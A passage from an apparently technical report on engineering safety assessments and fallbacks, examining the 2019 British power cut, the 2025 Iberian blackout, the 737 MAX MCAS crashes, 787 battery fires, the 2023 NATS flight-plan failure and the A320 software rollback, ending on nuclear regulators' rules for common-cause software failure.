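A grid operator has to match generation to demand every second. In Great Britain, the alternating current runs at 50 hertz (cycles per second), and the frequency falls when demand exceeds supply. The operator, National Grid ESO, holds generators and batteries in reserve to replace a sudden loss. Its standard assumes that only one of a defined set of faults happens at a time. On 9 August 2019, the largest single loss it had to plan for was 969 megawatts (MW), and it held enough reserve to cover 1,000 MW.

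At 16:52 lightning struck a power line north of London. The line's protection cleared the fault within a tenth of a second, as designed. Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020), by the energy regulator, gives the losses that followed:

| Time after the strike | What disconnected | MW lost |
|---|---|---|
| About a second | Small generators reacting to the jolt in voltage | 150 |
| About a second | Most of the Hornsea 1 offshore wind farm | 737 |
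| About a second | Steam turbine at Little Barford power station | 244 |
| About a second | Small generators reacting to the speed of the fall in frequency | 350–430 |
| About a minute | First gas turbine at Little Barford | 210 |
| About a minute | Small generators reacting to a frequency of 49 hertz | 200 |
| A minute and a half | Second gas turbine at Little Barford, which staff shut down | 187 |

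When the grid's frequency fell below 48.8 hertz, automatic equipment disconnected 1.15 million customers as a last resort. This worked, and the frequency returned to 50 hertz within five minutes. All customers had power again within 45 minutes.

The wind farm and the steam turbine together lost 981 MW, which was nominally just within the reserve. Losses from the small generators brought the total to about 1,500 MW. Many of these generators were set to disconnect if the frequency fell faster than 0.125 hertz a second, because a rapid fall can mean that a local network has been cut off from the grid. In this case, the loss of other generators caused the rapid fall, and each small generator that disconnected made it worse.

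Two large power stations failed within a second of each other. Ofgem's preliminary view is that the lightning fault also caused the trip at Little Barford, so the two failures were probably not independent. Ofgem also found that a fault on a different line that day could have made the grid lose at least 1,600 MW, again because small generators would have disconnected. The reserve was too small for an event that counted as credible under the operator's rules. National Grid ESO argues that the rules don't require it to cover losses of small generators, and Ofgem did not find that it had broken the rules.

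Reserve providers that were supposed to respond within ten seconds also delivered 17 per cent less than promised, though Ofgem doubts that full delivery would have prevented the power cut. Some reserve providers couldn't help because the emergency disconnection had cut them off too. Part of the operator's planning was also out of date. Its model of how demand helps to slow a fall in frequency was based on eight events in 2016 and 2017, when demand was higher.

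The fault at Hornsea was in how two control systems interacted. The wind farm's onshore system responded correctly to the dip in voltage, but the offshore turbine controllers reacted incorrectly to the fluctuations that followed, and the two systems began to oscillate against each other. A report by the farm's operator, Ørsted, printed in National Grid ESO's *Appendices to the Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019), describes this as an electrical resonance with too little damping. A similar oscillation had occurred ten minutes earlier and died away by itself.

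No one had recently changed the wind farm's controllers, but an update was planned. Simulations had shown problems with voltage control at the farm's full output of 1,200 MW, and Ørsted intended to install the manufacturer's correction on 13 August. It installed the correction on 10 August instead, the day after the power cut. The simulations had not predicted problems at 799 MW, the farm's output when the lightning struck. The farm was still being built and had passed every test so far, but the voltage tests at full capacity had not yet been done.

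Some water pumping stations lost power and, according to Ofgem, their backup supplies didn't connect automatically. Several thousand customers had problems with their running water as a result.

### Trains that their drivers could not restart

The railway suffered the worst disruption, although it kept its power almost everywhere. Two types of commuter train run by Govia Thameslink Railway, Classes 700 and 717, shut down when the frequency fell below 49 hertz. Other trains on the same lines kept going. The main standard for railway power allows frequencies down to 47 hertz, but a note in it permits trains to disconnect below 49. The manufacturer, Siemens, had followed that note in its design. Govia Thameslink says the specification called for trains to keep running for short periods at 48.5 hertz.

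A driver could normally restart such a train by resetting its battery, which took about ten minutes. But Siemens had recognized that a driver who didn't know why the train had shut down might restore power to a damaged component and start a fire. A new software version therefore made some shutdowns permanent until a technician arrived with a laptop. The conditions for a permanent shutdown included low supply frequency, according to the Office of Rail and Road's *Report following railway power disruption on 9th August 2019* (2020). Siemens later accepted that this condition should not have been included.

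The operator was installing the new version train by train. Drivers could restart trains with version 3.25, while those with version 3.27 needed a technician. The published counts differ:

| Account | Trains shut down | Restarted by drivers | Restarted by technicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Rail and Road | 29 | 7 | 22 (30 in its conclusion) |
| Ofgem | 29 | "some" | 22 |
| Govia Thameslink, in National Grid ESO's appendices | about 60 | 27 or 28 | about 30 |

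The regulators may have left out trains that drivers restarted quickly, but none of the accounts explains the difference. The Office of Rail and Road and Govia Thameslink agree that the software version determined who could restart a train.

This incident is unusually good evidence about the effects of an update because trains of the same types, some running the earlier version and some the updated one, met the same disturbance at the same moment. In most accidents, investigators can only guess what the earlier version would have done. The update was a reasonable response to a real hazard, but it removed the fallback for a different hazard.

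The Office of Rail and Road points out that most permanent shutdowns come from a fault in one train, so they rarely affect many trains at once. But supply frequency is the same for every train on the network, so a change in it can affect many at once. Only 17 or 18 technicians were available at first, and many of the trains were hard to reach. That was enough technicians for separate breakdowns but too few for many trains shutting down together, as in the earlier example of ten towns sharing three emergency crews.

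Siemens and Govia Thameslink decided against going back to the old software version because they feared it would leave too few trains fit for service. Siemens wrote a correction instead. Power had returned to every home within 45 minutes. But rail delays lasted into Sunday 11 August, according to *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* by E3C, a committee of government, regulator and industry. The Office of Rail and Road, however, says that full service returned within 24 hours.

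### Rising voltage in Spain and Portugal

The shared quantity in the Spanish and Portuguese blackout of 28 April 2025 was voltage, which rose, rather than frequency, which fell in the British power cut. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) summarises the final report of a panel of 49 experts convened by Europe's grid operators. It describes the event as the first blackout on the continental European grid to result from a series of generator disconnections and rising voltage.

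Grid voltage depends largely on reactive power, the part of an alternating current that flows back and forth without delivering energy. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage, and power stations can absorb it, which lowers the voltage. According to a presentation on the blackout by EPRI (2025), most renewable plants in Spain ran at a fixed power factor, meaning that they exchanged reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. Spanish rules had required plants to be able to control voltage for years, but the grid operator had not used this ability and planned to start in late 2025.

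The fallback for a plant facing high voltage was to disconnect to protect itself. Grid planners assumed that other plants would keep the voltage within limits. According to Meyer-Tien's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*, the rules let generators switch off at 435 or 440 kilovolts, which left too little margin above normal operation.

Before the collapse, power began to swing slowly back and forth across the European grid. NREL, a US national laboratory, identifies two episodes, with swings of about 0.2 and 0.6 cycles a second. Operators reduced the swings, but some of their actions also raised the voltage. At 12:32 generators in Spain began to disconnect. Those that had been absorbing reactive power stopped doing so, the voltage rose further, and more generators reached their limits. By 12:33:23, according to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage*, the peninsula had separated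 electrically from the rest of Europe.

A simple calculation shows why the margin matters. Suppose each disconnection raises the voltage enough to cause g further disconnections on average. One initial disconnection then leads to a total of

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 / (1 − g), if g is less than 1.

The total is 2 when g is 0.5 and 10 when g is 0.9. When g is 1 or above, the series has no limit and the cascade continues until something else stops it. Bringing the trip level closer to the normal voltage raises g. A classical PRA contains the failure rates of individual generators, which give no information about g.

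Spain and Portugal lost all their electricity demand, 25,638 MW and 5,900 MW respectively, according to the trade site Digital Substation. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the collapse took less than 90 seconds and affected more than 50 million people. No control room could have organised a manual response to the cascade in that time. The slower fallback, restarting the grid, worked, taking about 12 hours in Portugal and almost 16 in Spain.

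The panel's summary doesn't mention a software update or any other recent change to a controller, but the grid around the controllers had changed. EPRI notes that solar plants in the regions had left Spain's main 400-kilovolt lines very lightly loaded, which raises the voltage. Its presentation also charts the hours of high voltage and the number of plants that overvoltage protection had tripped, so these conditions were visible before anyone had seen them occur together. This resembles drift, because the rules for voltage control stayed the same while the grid moved away from the conditions they suited.

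People still dispute who was responsible for the Iberian blackout. The Spanish government's 2025 report described several causes, including miscalculations by the grid operator, Red Eléctrica (Industrial News, *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*). Red Eléctrica blamed power stations for not controlling voltage as required, and it denied any wrongdoing again after ENTSO-E's report (PV Tech, *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*). Others blamed Spain's reliance on renewable energy, but the government and some experts reject this (Maturana and Blackburn, 2026). Red Eléctrica had a member on ENTSO-E's panel, but so did many regulators and foreign operators, and experts from two unaffected countries led it. The panel described several interacting causes, which is compatible with mistakes by both the operator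 and the power stations.

### Shared causes and interacting devices

An analyst can add each of the three nuclear cases to a fault tree once someone has identified its shared cause. "Fire in the cable gap", "surge from the grid" and "flood in the basement" can each be a basic event that disables several branches at once. Thinking of these events is the hard part. At Forsmark, though, tracing what the diesel generators needed in order to connect would have shown that they depended on the uninterruptible supplies, even if nobody had imagined the surge.

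The grid cascades are harder to fit into a tree. Many of the small British generators disconnected as their settings required, and the damage came from the order and speed of the disconnections. An entry for "small generators disconnect" would need a probability that depends on how many others have already disconnected. Engineers can study this with a simulation of the grid over time, provided it includes the settings of all the devices that matter.

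Those settings are hard to get. Ofgem heard that some small generators may have limits, built in by the manufacturers, that neither the owners nor the local network operators knew about. It estimated that small generators lost 1,300 to 1,500 MW in total, possibly more than the large power stations lost, but couldn't fully explain the loss because nobody monitors small generators' output in real time.

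Shared causes and cascades also need different remedies. Separate rooms, separate power sources and different designs protect against a shared cause. They do much less against a cascade, since generators from ten manufacturers will still disconnect together if they all follow the same rule. Adding more such generators can enlarge the cascade. With wider margins, or settings that make devices disconnect at different levels, each disconnection would trigger fewer others.

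Common-cause and cascading failures can occur in the same event. The British trains stopped because they ran the same program and received the same input, not because they were reacting to each other. Their shutdown was therefore a common-cause failure at the end of a cascade.

### No learned controllers among the five

None of these accidents involved a learned controller, so they provide no evidence about how often one would fail. But they show weaknesses that have little to do with how a controller was made. A learned controller can also share a power supply with its backup, receive an update that removes a way of restarting it, or pass tests run at only two thirds of full load.

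Copies of one learned model would probably fail together, much as the trains did, when they all received the same unusual readings. On a grid, learned controllers could do better than fixed limits if developers trained them to stay connected when the system needs them. They could also respond to each other in ways no one has simulated, as the power stations' conventional controls did.

A failure would be harder to explain with a learned controller. Investigators could trace the trains' behaviour to one entry in a list of shutdown conditions, and Siemens could correct it. A learned controller may have no such entry. Investigators would need a full record of its inputs and the exact version of the model to replay the event, so an operator that retrains its controller every month would have to keep every old version. Even a perfect replay might not show why the controller acted as it did.

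### The days when nothing happened

Investigators study the day an assumption failed and seldom count the days it held. The owner of Britain's transmission lines says in National Grid ESO's appendices that many storms cross the country each year and that lightning strikes normally pass without further incident. If the wind farm and the turbine had kept running through this strike, nobody would have published a report on the reserve. The five cases were chosen because something went wrong, so they can establish that separate systems sometimes fail together, but not whether this happens in one disturbance in ten or one in a million.

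How recently a system was changed can be a poor guide to whether the change caused an accident. If a utility updates its controller every week, any accident will come within seven days of an update, even if the updates are harmless. The faulty devices at Forsmark had been in place for about a year, so a search for recent changes could easily have missed them.

Some causes also remain unknown. The control system shut down Little Barford's steam turbine because three speed sensors disagreed, and Ofgem reported that nobody had established why they disagreed. In the Iberian case, Insurance Journal (2025) noted missing data and unexplained losses of generation in the panel's first report. These gaps tend to be largest for small devices that nobody monitors, so published accounts probably understate the role of such devices in a cascade.

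A grid operator could learn more by investigating near misses as thoroughly as blackouts. Hornsea's voltage swing ten minutes before the lightning caused no loss of power, and Ørsted found it only when reviewing data after the power cut. Before a million people lost power, the operator could have estimated how often disturbances cause such swings by counting the disturbances that did and those that did not.

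## Investigations of aircraft and air traffic control

Aviation authorities routinely investigate near misses as well as crashes, and manufacturers have to meet numerical safety targets before an airliner enters service. Investigators can therefore compare what a safety analysis assumed with what happened.

### The one-in-a-billion target

To certify an airliner in the United States or Europe, the manufacturer lists the ways its systems could fail and sorts these "failure conditions" by severity. Each class has its own limit:

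| Class | Typical effect | Average limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, perhaps some injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to be reliable, or a few deaths | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

Regulators call the last limit "extremely improbable". They add that no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, however unlikely that failure is.

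European guidance derives the limit of one in a billion flight hours from past accident rates. Airliners historically had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. The guidance assumes that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic conditions and divides this rate equally among them. A condition missing from the manufacturer's list has no limit. If the manufacturer classes a catastrophic condition as major, the condition is allowed to happen 10,000 times as often as it should be.

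A fault's severity class depends on what analysts believe the system can do and how they expect the crew to respond. If they assume that pilots will correct the fault within seconds, its effect looks mild.

The probability targets also leave out mistakes in software. The guidance accepts that nobody can put a credible number on these, so the severity class instead determines how strictly the manufacturer must develop and check the program. (A later section covers the rules for machine learning.)

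### The Boeing 737 MAX's automatic trim

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019. The crashes together killed 346 people. On both flights, a program repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a false reading.

The program was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX's engines are larger and further forward than those on earlier 737s, which makes the nose rise too easily in some manoeuvres. MCAS counters this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

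Boeing first designed MCAS for steep turns at high speed. It activated only when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) and the g-force were both high, and it could move the stabiliser by up to about 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where the g-force stays normal. It dropped the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

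After this change, a false angle-of-attack reading was enough to trigger MCAS whenever the flaps were up and the autopilot was off. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any given flight.

Boeing had classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as major. Indonesia's accident investigators, in their final report of 2019, note that this class did not require a fault tree. Boeing's reason for keeping the class after the change was that the stabiliser has less effect at low speed, so a larger movement need not be more dangerous. That is correct aerodynamics, but the change also made the result depend more on how quickly the pilots reacted. MCAS moves the stabiliser by about 0.27 degrees a second:

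| Time before the pilots respond | Movement with the 0.6-degree limit | Movement with the 2.5-degree limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 0.8 degrees |
| 10 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

A slow crew faced no more movement than a quick one under the old limit, but three times as much under the new limit.

Boeing assumed that pilots would begin to respond within three seconds, and tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) pointed out in 2019 that the tests left out other effects of a failed sensor. On the accident flights, these included a shaking control column that warned of a stall, and warnings about airspeed and altitude. A US House of Representatives committee later reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session and had judged the result catastrophic.

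Analysts also treated several unwanted activations as no worse than one, because they expected the pilots to undo each of them fully. MCAS stopped if a pilot used the electric trim switches, but it could start again five seconds after the pilot released them. If the crew undid only part of each movement, the stabilizer would end up further nose-down after each activation.

### An assessment that did not keep up

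The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked a panel of experts from ten aviation authorities and NASA to review how it had certified the aircraft. The panel, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that engineers did not consistently update the safety assessments as the design of MCAS changed. Reuters quotes the panel's finding that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete function in the documents Boeing submitted. Each document covered only part of MCAS, so none had to address the combination of a false reading, a larger movement, a repeated command and a distracted crew.

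The FAA was poorly placed to notice the change to MCAS. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports the panel's finding that the agency knew too little about MCAS and had limited involvement in overseeing it. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, some of them under what the panel called "undue pressures". The US Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew about the larger movement but key certification engineers did not.

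The people judging the change lacked a full description of it, and its effects depended on an assumption about pilots that Boeing had only partly tested.

The Indonesian investigators also found that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were consistent with industry guidelines, so another manufacturer might have made the same mistake. They listed nine contributing factors, several of which were unrelated to the safety assessment. For example, a repair shop had set the replacement sensor about 21 degrees wrong, and Lion Air's technicians did not catch the error when they installed the sensor. But sensors fail, and a design required to survive any single failure would have allowed for a faulty one.

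### Pilots as the fallback for MCAS

If MCAS activated wrongly, the pilots' fallback was to cut power to the stabiliser motor with two switches and turn a wheel by hand. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual because it expected them to recognise the symptoms of a runaway stabiliser, which they already trained for.

The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its flight the day before. That crew took more than three minutes to use the cutout switches, with a third pilot helping in the cockpit, and then flew on safely to Jakarta. On the accident flight, the captain countered MCAS more than twenty times with the trim switches without using the cutout switches. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small.

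After the first crash, the FAA told airlines that crews should cut power to the trim motor if MCAS wrongly pushed the nose down. The Ethiopian crew did this, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail made the manual trim wheel too hard to turn. The crew restored power to the motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS and an electrical fault in the sensor. The NTSB and its French counterpart, the BEA, replied that a bird had probably struck the sensor and that the crew's handling deserved more attention. In particular, the pilots had left the engines at take-off power, which is why the aircraft was flying so fast.

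The manual fallback worked on one of the three flights known to have needed it. Simulator experiments had already found that pilots respond less consistently when an emergency is unexpected.

Between the two crashes, the FAA estimated the risk of letting the aircraft fly while Boeing rewrote the MCAS software. According to the House committee's 2020 report, the agency assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly within ten seconds. Even so, it predicted about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if the software stayed unchanged. The FAA judged the risk acceptable for the months the rewrite would take. If the 99 per cent figure was right, the first crew to face the fault with the new instructions had a 1 per cent chance of losing the aircraft.

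Airlines could not go back to an earlier version of MCAS because Boeing had made the change before the first delivery. They could not fly the MAX without MCAS either, because the aircraft needed it to meet the handling rules. The only fallback was to ground the whole fleet, and the grounding lasted 20 months in the United States. The FAA's *Preliminary Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* lists the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two problems. The new version of MCAS compares readings from both sensors, acts only once per event, and can't move the stabiliser further than a pilot can counter by pulling on the column.

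The MAX was supposed to warn pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but because of another software mistake, the warning worked only on aircraft with an optional display. Lion Air had not bought the display, so its pilots did not get the warning. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, judged that it did not affect safety, and planned to correct it in a 2020 update.

### Battery fires on the Boeing 787

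On 7 January 2013, cleaners found smoke in the cabin of a Japan Airlines Boeing 787 at Boston airport after the passengers and crew had left, according to the NTSB's *Boeing 787 Battery Fire*. A mechanic found flames at the lithium-ion battery that starts the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail. Nine days later, another battery of the same type failed in flight on an All Nippon Airways 787, and the crew made an emergency landing.

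AVweb's *Battery Short Circuit Led To 787 Fire* reports that Boeing had predicted a 787 battery would give off smoke about once in 10 million flight hours, but that two did so within the fleet's first 100,000 hours. At the predicted rate, the expected number of failures in that time was 0.01, and the chance of two or more was about 1 in 20,000. The two failures suggest a rate about 200 times the prediction, though the true factor is uncertain with so few events. The 90 per cent interval runs from about 36 to 630 times the prediction, so bad luck is a poor explanation.

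The prediction drew on other companies' experience with similar batteries, a reasonable source for a new design. The larger mistake was about what happens after a cell fails. Boeing knew that a cell could short-circuit internally. In 2006 the battery's manufacturer had caused a short circuit by driving a nail into a cell, which gave off smoke but didn't catch fire. Boeing concluded that a short circuit would stay in one cell and that only overcharging could cause a fire, so it designed the charging system to make overcharging extremely improbable.

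In Boston, a short circuit in one cell overheated the cells next to it, and the failure spread through the battery. The NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014) is the full investigation report. In its statement of probable cause, quoted by FlightGlobal, the NTSB blames Boeing for not designing against the worst effects of an internal short circuit and the FAA for not noticing this flaw. AIN's *NTSB Cites Deficient Safety Assessment by Boeing in 787 Fire* (2014) adds that manufacturers had too little guidance on how to justify key assumptions in a safety assessment.

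Boeing had listed the event, but its analysis stopped one step too early. An event tree would have needed another fork for whether the failure spread to the next cell, which the nail test seemed to have settled. The NTSB later recommended testing batteries as they would be installed in the aircraft.

A battery is much simpler than a controller, and nobody had changed this one in service. The response is still useful for planning fallbacks because investigators never established what caused the short circuits. Boeing could not remove the cause, so it put more insulation between the cells and enclosed the battery in a steel box that vents smoke outside the aircraft. The grounding lasted about three months. In January 2014, a battery failed on a parked Japan Airlines 787, as *B788, Boston MA USA, 2013* notes. This time the damage did not spread through the battery. One success is little evidence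 of a low failure rate, but the protections worked even though nobody had identified the cause.

### The flight plan that stopped a system and its backup

NATS, which runs most of Britain's air traffic control, receives a flight plan for each aircraft before it enters British airspace. A program extracts the British part of the route and passes it to the systems that air traffic controllers use. On 28 August 2023, a bank holiday, the program received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris.

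The plan came in two forms, the route as the airline had filed it and a longer version in which a European office had filled in the intermediate waypoints. The program failed as follows:

1. It found the points in the longer version where the aircraft would enter and leave British airspace.
2. It looked for the same two points in the airline's version. The entry point was there but the exit point was not, which is normal, because airlines don't have to list every point along an airway.
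3. It tried the next points after the exit instead, until it reached one called DVL, for Deauville in northern France.
4. It found DVL in the airline's version, but this was a different DVL, at Devils Lake in North Dakota, which the aircraft would pass hours before reaching Britain.
5. The flight now seemed to leave British airspace before entering it. The program could not extract a route between the two points, so it stopped.

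The program stopped, as its designers intended. They preferred no data to wrong data, because a wrong route could mislead a controller. The backup then took over, received the same plan, ran the same software and stopped too. The whole sequence took less than 20 seconds. A fault tree that gave the two systems independent failure probabilities would have made their failing together look almost impossible.

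The program had processed more than 15 million plans in about five years without this failure. By the testing formula, that record supports 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate was below one in 5 million plans. At 3 million plans a year, that still allows up to 0.6 failures a year. Despite its good record, NATS had no strong reason to expect another five years without a failure.

The fallback was to enter flight plans by hand. NATS also had about four hours' worth of plans already in its systems, which served as a buffer like the water utility's tank. Staff could process only about 60 plans an hour, compared with several hundred normally, so NATS limited the number of flights before the stored plans ran out. The fallback let controllers keep aircraft safely apart, but most of the service was lost, and about 700,000 passengers had flights cancelled or delayed, according to Aviation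 News Online's *UK CAA publishes 2023 NATS failure interim report*.

The repair took longer than the four hours. CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), written by a panel for Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, describes the delay. The engineer on site began the standard checks at once. A more senior engineer, on call at home, heard about the problem 34 minutes later, and staff could not readily verify that engineer's login because of the system's design, according to Newswav's *Engineer's password problem contributed to air traffic control failure* (2024). After remote attempts failed, the senior engineer took about an hour and a half to reach the site. NATS did not ask the software's supplier for help until more than four hours after the failure.

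A crew that had planned for a broken machine would probably have fixed one within four hours, since restarting or replacing it usually works. Here a restart did not help while the same flight plan was still waiting to be processed. The engineers had to find that flight plan among all the others, and the error message gave them little help. As with the water utility's faulty update, a repair time based on hardware failures would have been too short.

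No one had changed the program that day. Two waypoints had shared a name for years, and the rules allowed it. The program failed only on a particular combination of route, filing style and name. Testers could have found the fault only by trying that combination or by asking what the program should do when a name appears twice.

### The Airbus A320 and its earlier software

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancun to Newark suddenly pitched down at 35,000 feet in clear, smooth air. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the movement after four or five seconds. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, but four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, according to a copy of the investigators' record published by the independent website NTSB Reports (2025).

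JetBlue traced the drop of the aircraft's nose to one of its two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which move control surfaces on the tail and wings. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* quotes the airline's report of a fault in the second ELAC. An early notice by the French investigators, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, reports that the aircraft was probably switching between the computers at the time. If so, it was moving to its backup when the nose dropped, or had just done so.

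Airbus suspected that radiation had corrupted data in the computer. Its notice to airlines, quoted by AirInsight, identified a weakness in one model of the computer, the ELAC B, when it ran software version L104. On 28 November the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ordered airlines to stop using L104 on the affected aircraft by the end of the next day. EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025) warned that, in the worst case, the elevator could move without a command and overstress the aircraft's structure. After the deadline, an affected aircraft could make only up to three flights, without passengers, to reach a workshop.

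Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025) reported that about 6,000 aircraft might need the fix. In the United States, FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covered 2,007 aircraft but estimated that only about 550 had an affected configuration. It estimated labour at three hours, or $255, per aircraft.

### How radiation could matter to a software update

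Fast particles from space constantly reach cruising altitude. If one strikes a computer's memory, it can turn a 0 into a 1 or the reverse, which engineers call a single event upset. Although the upset happens in hardware, new software could make it dangerous.

Daniels (2026) explains in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* that airliners mostly don't use radiation-proof chips, which are bigger, slower and heavier, and rely mainly on redundant channels that vote on the result. Programmers add a second layer of protection. Daniels worked on the Airbus A380's landing gear, where the program kept three copies of every critical value so it could detect a corrupted copy and restore it from another.

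Daniels suspects that L104 added a function whose output the other channels did not check, and that the program did not protect the function's data well enough. He says this is a guess. If he is right, a particle hitting the same chip would be harmless under the old version but dangerous under the new one, even though a parts count would give both versions the same failure rate.

The source of the radiation is also in doubt. Airbus referred to "intense solar radiation", but *Single Event Upset*, by the Belgian solar research centre SIDC, says that no burst of solar particles was under way that day and that a cosmic ray from outside the solar system is more likely. It also says that Airbus reached the radiation explanation by ruling out every other scenario it tried in a simulator connected to real aircraft components. This method can identify the right cause only if somebody has thought of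 it.

A severe solar storm followed on 11–12 November, before the order, and raised radiation at cruising altitude to nearly ten times its normal level. EASA's orders mention only the October event. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because a few hours at that level add only as much radiation as a day or two of normal flying.

The NTSB had not published a final cause when EASA replaced its order in July 2026. The investigators' record lists a concern with the software's design as a possible contributing factor. Thales, which makes the computer, told reporters that the computer met Airbus's specification and that Thales was not responsible for the software in question, according to *Συναγερμός στην παγκόσμια αεροπλοΐα* in the Greek outlet Reporter.gr.

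Airlines had to return every affected aircraft to an earlier version, L103+. On about two thirds of them, they only had to reload it, according to industry sources cited in Dawn's *Airbus recalls A320s after flight-control incident* (2025). Some of the remaining aircraft needed a different computer, because certain units can't load new software on board. SIDC reports that fewer than 100 aircraft were still waiting by 1 December. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) still bans L104 on these aircraft but allows later approved computers, so airlines no longer have to use L103+.

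The order came 29 days after the incident. Returning to an earlier version worked because Airbus knew which version had been good, airlines could still obtain it, and it was still compatible with the rest of the aircraft.

### Comparing the omissions and the fallbacks

| Case | What the analysis left out | Fallback during the event | Remedy for the whole fleet or network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | Slow pilots facing a stronger program, with repeated commands and other alarms | Pilots; worked on one flight of three | Grounding, then a redesign |
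| 787 batteries | A short circuit that spreads from cell to cell | Evacuation or emergency landing; nobody died | Grounding, then a steel box |
| British flight plans | Two waypoints with the same name in one plan | Identical backup failed; manual entry worked at low capacity | Limits on traffic, then corrected software |
| A320 | Probably corrupted data that the new version did not catch | Autopilot corrected the pitch; 22 minor injuries | Earlier software version |

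Only the MAX and the A320 involved a changed controller. The MAX changed during development, when the safety assessment was still open and would have been easiest to revise. The A320's software changed in service, and according to Airbus, the change weakened a protection in the earlier version. The flight-planning program had not changed, but it received an input it could not process. A rule requiring a new assessment after every update might have caught the problems with the MAX and the A320, but would have missed those in the other cases.

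The fallbacks that worked best needed little diagnosis. The A320's autopilot corrected the aircraft's attitude without identifying the cause, the steel box contains a fire whatever started it, and NATS could limit traffic before anyone understood the fault. The MAX crews, however, had to recognise a program they had not heard of, or knew only from a bulletin, while several misleading alarms sounded. NATS could also keep aircraft waiting on the ground, whereas pilots cannot safely shut down an aircraft in flight.

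### Why flying is so safe anyway

Defenders of aviation's methods can cite its safety record. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of death per boarding fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 7.9 million in 2008–2017 and 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a period that includes both MAX crashes. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024. At roughly two hours a flight, the certification targets would allow about eight accidents a year from system failures alone, more than the industry had from all causes that year.

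This record doesn't confirm the individual estimates, some of which were badly wrong. A likelier explanation is that airlines and authorities report failures and correct them across the whole fleet. Suppose a hidden fault causes r events a year in a fleet, a fraction c of these events are fatal crashes, and engineers correct the fault D years after the first event. The expected number of crashes before the correction is

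c × (1 + r × D).

If there are two events a year, one in twenty is fatal, and the fault takes a month to correct, this gives about 0.06 crashes. If events happen at the same rate but half are fatal and correction takes four months, it gives 0.83. When the fault is corrected almost immediately, r × D is close to zero. The result then depends on how survivable the events are rather than how often they happen, so underestimating the frequency does limited harm.

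The A320 was close to the first case, and the MAX to the second. The Lion Air crew who survived the fault reported some of the symptoms but not the shaking control column or their use of the cut-out switches, so technicians did not find the bad sensor overnight. The aircraft crashed the next day, and a second MAX crashed 132 days later. Reporting and correction can make up for an incomplete estimate only if the first event is survivable, somebody describes it fully, and the fleet is changed before it happens again.

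Engines, navigation, weather forecasts and training improved over the same decades as reporting, so the falling death rate doesn't show how much each contributed. Aviation also has thousands of nearly identical aircraft. One incident on a JetBlue flight led to software changes across a large part of the world's fleet, but all of those aircraft may have had the same weakness until then. A water utility with the only controller of its kind can't learn from incidents at other utilities in this way.

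## What regulators and planners require

Owners of power stations and water networks seldom have thousands of identical machines to learn from, as airlines do, so regulators ask them to prepare for controller failures before any happen. Owners can assume that the controller will fail, restrict how it changes, limit what it can do, or have staff watch it and practise running the system without it. Official documents reliably show what regulators ask for, but most offer little evidence that the measures work.

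### Assuming that the software fails

Since 1993 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has required applicants to analyse shared failures of digital safety equipment without first estimating how likely they are. According to the NRC's description of the policy, given when its staff asked to change it, the applicant takes each event in the plant's safety analysis, such as a broken pipe, and assumes that a shared fault makes the digital system fail at the same time. If this could disable a safety function, the plant needs a "diverse means", which is either another way to perform that function or a way to perform a different function that also keeps the reactor safe.

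This replaces a disputed probability with 1. The planner at the water utility would assume that the controller fails and ask what happens next. The crew fails 1 time in 100 if the controller stops with an alarm, but is too late half the time if it fails silently. The result for silent failures shows that the plan is weak, without anyone having to estimate how often they happen.

In 2023 the commissioners revised the policy to allow more use of risk estimates. Veil (2023), in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, gives the new text, which has four points:

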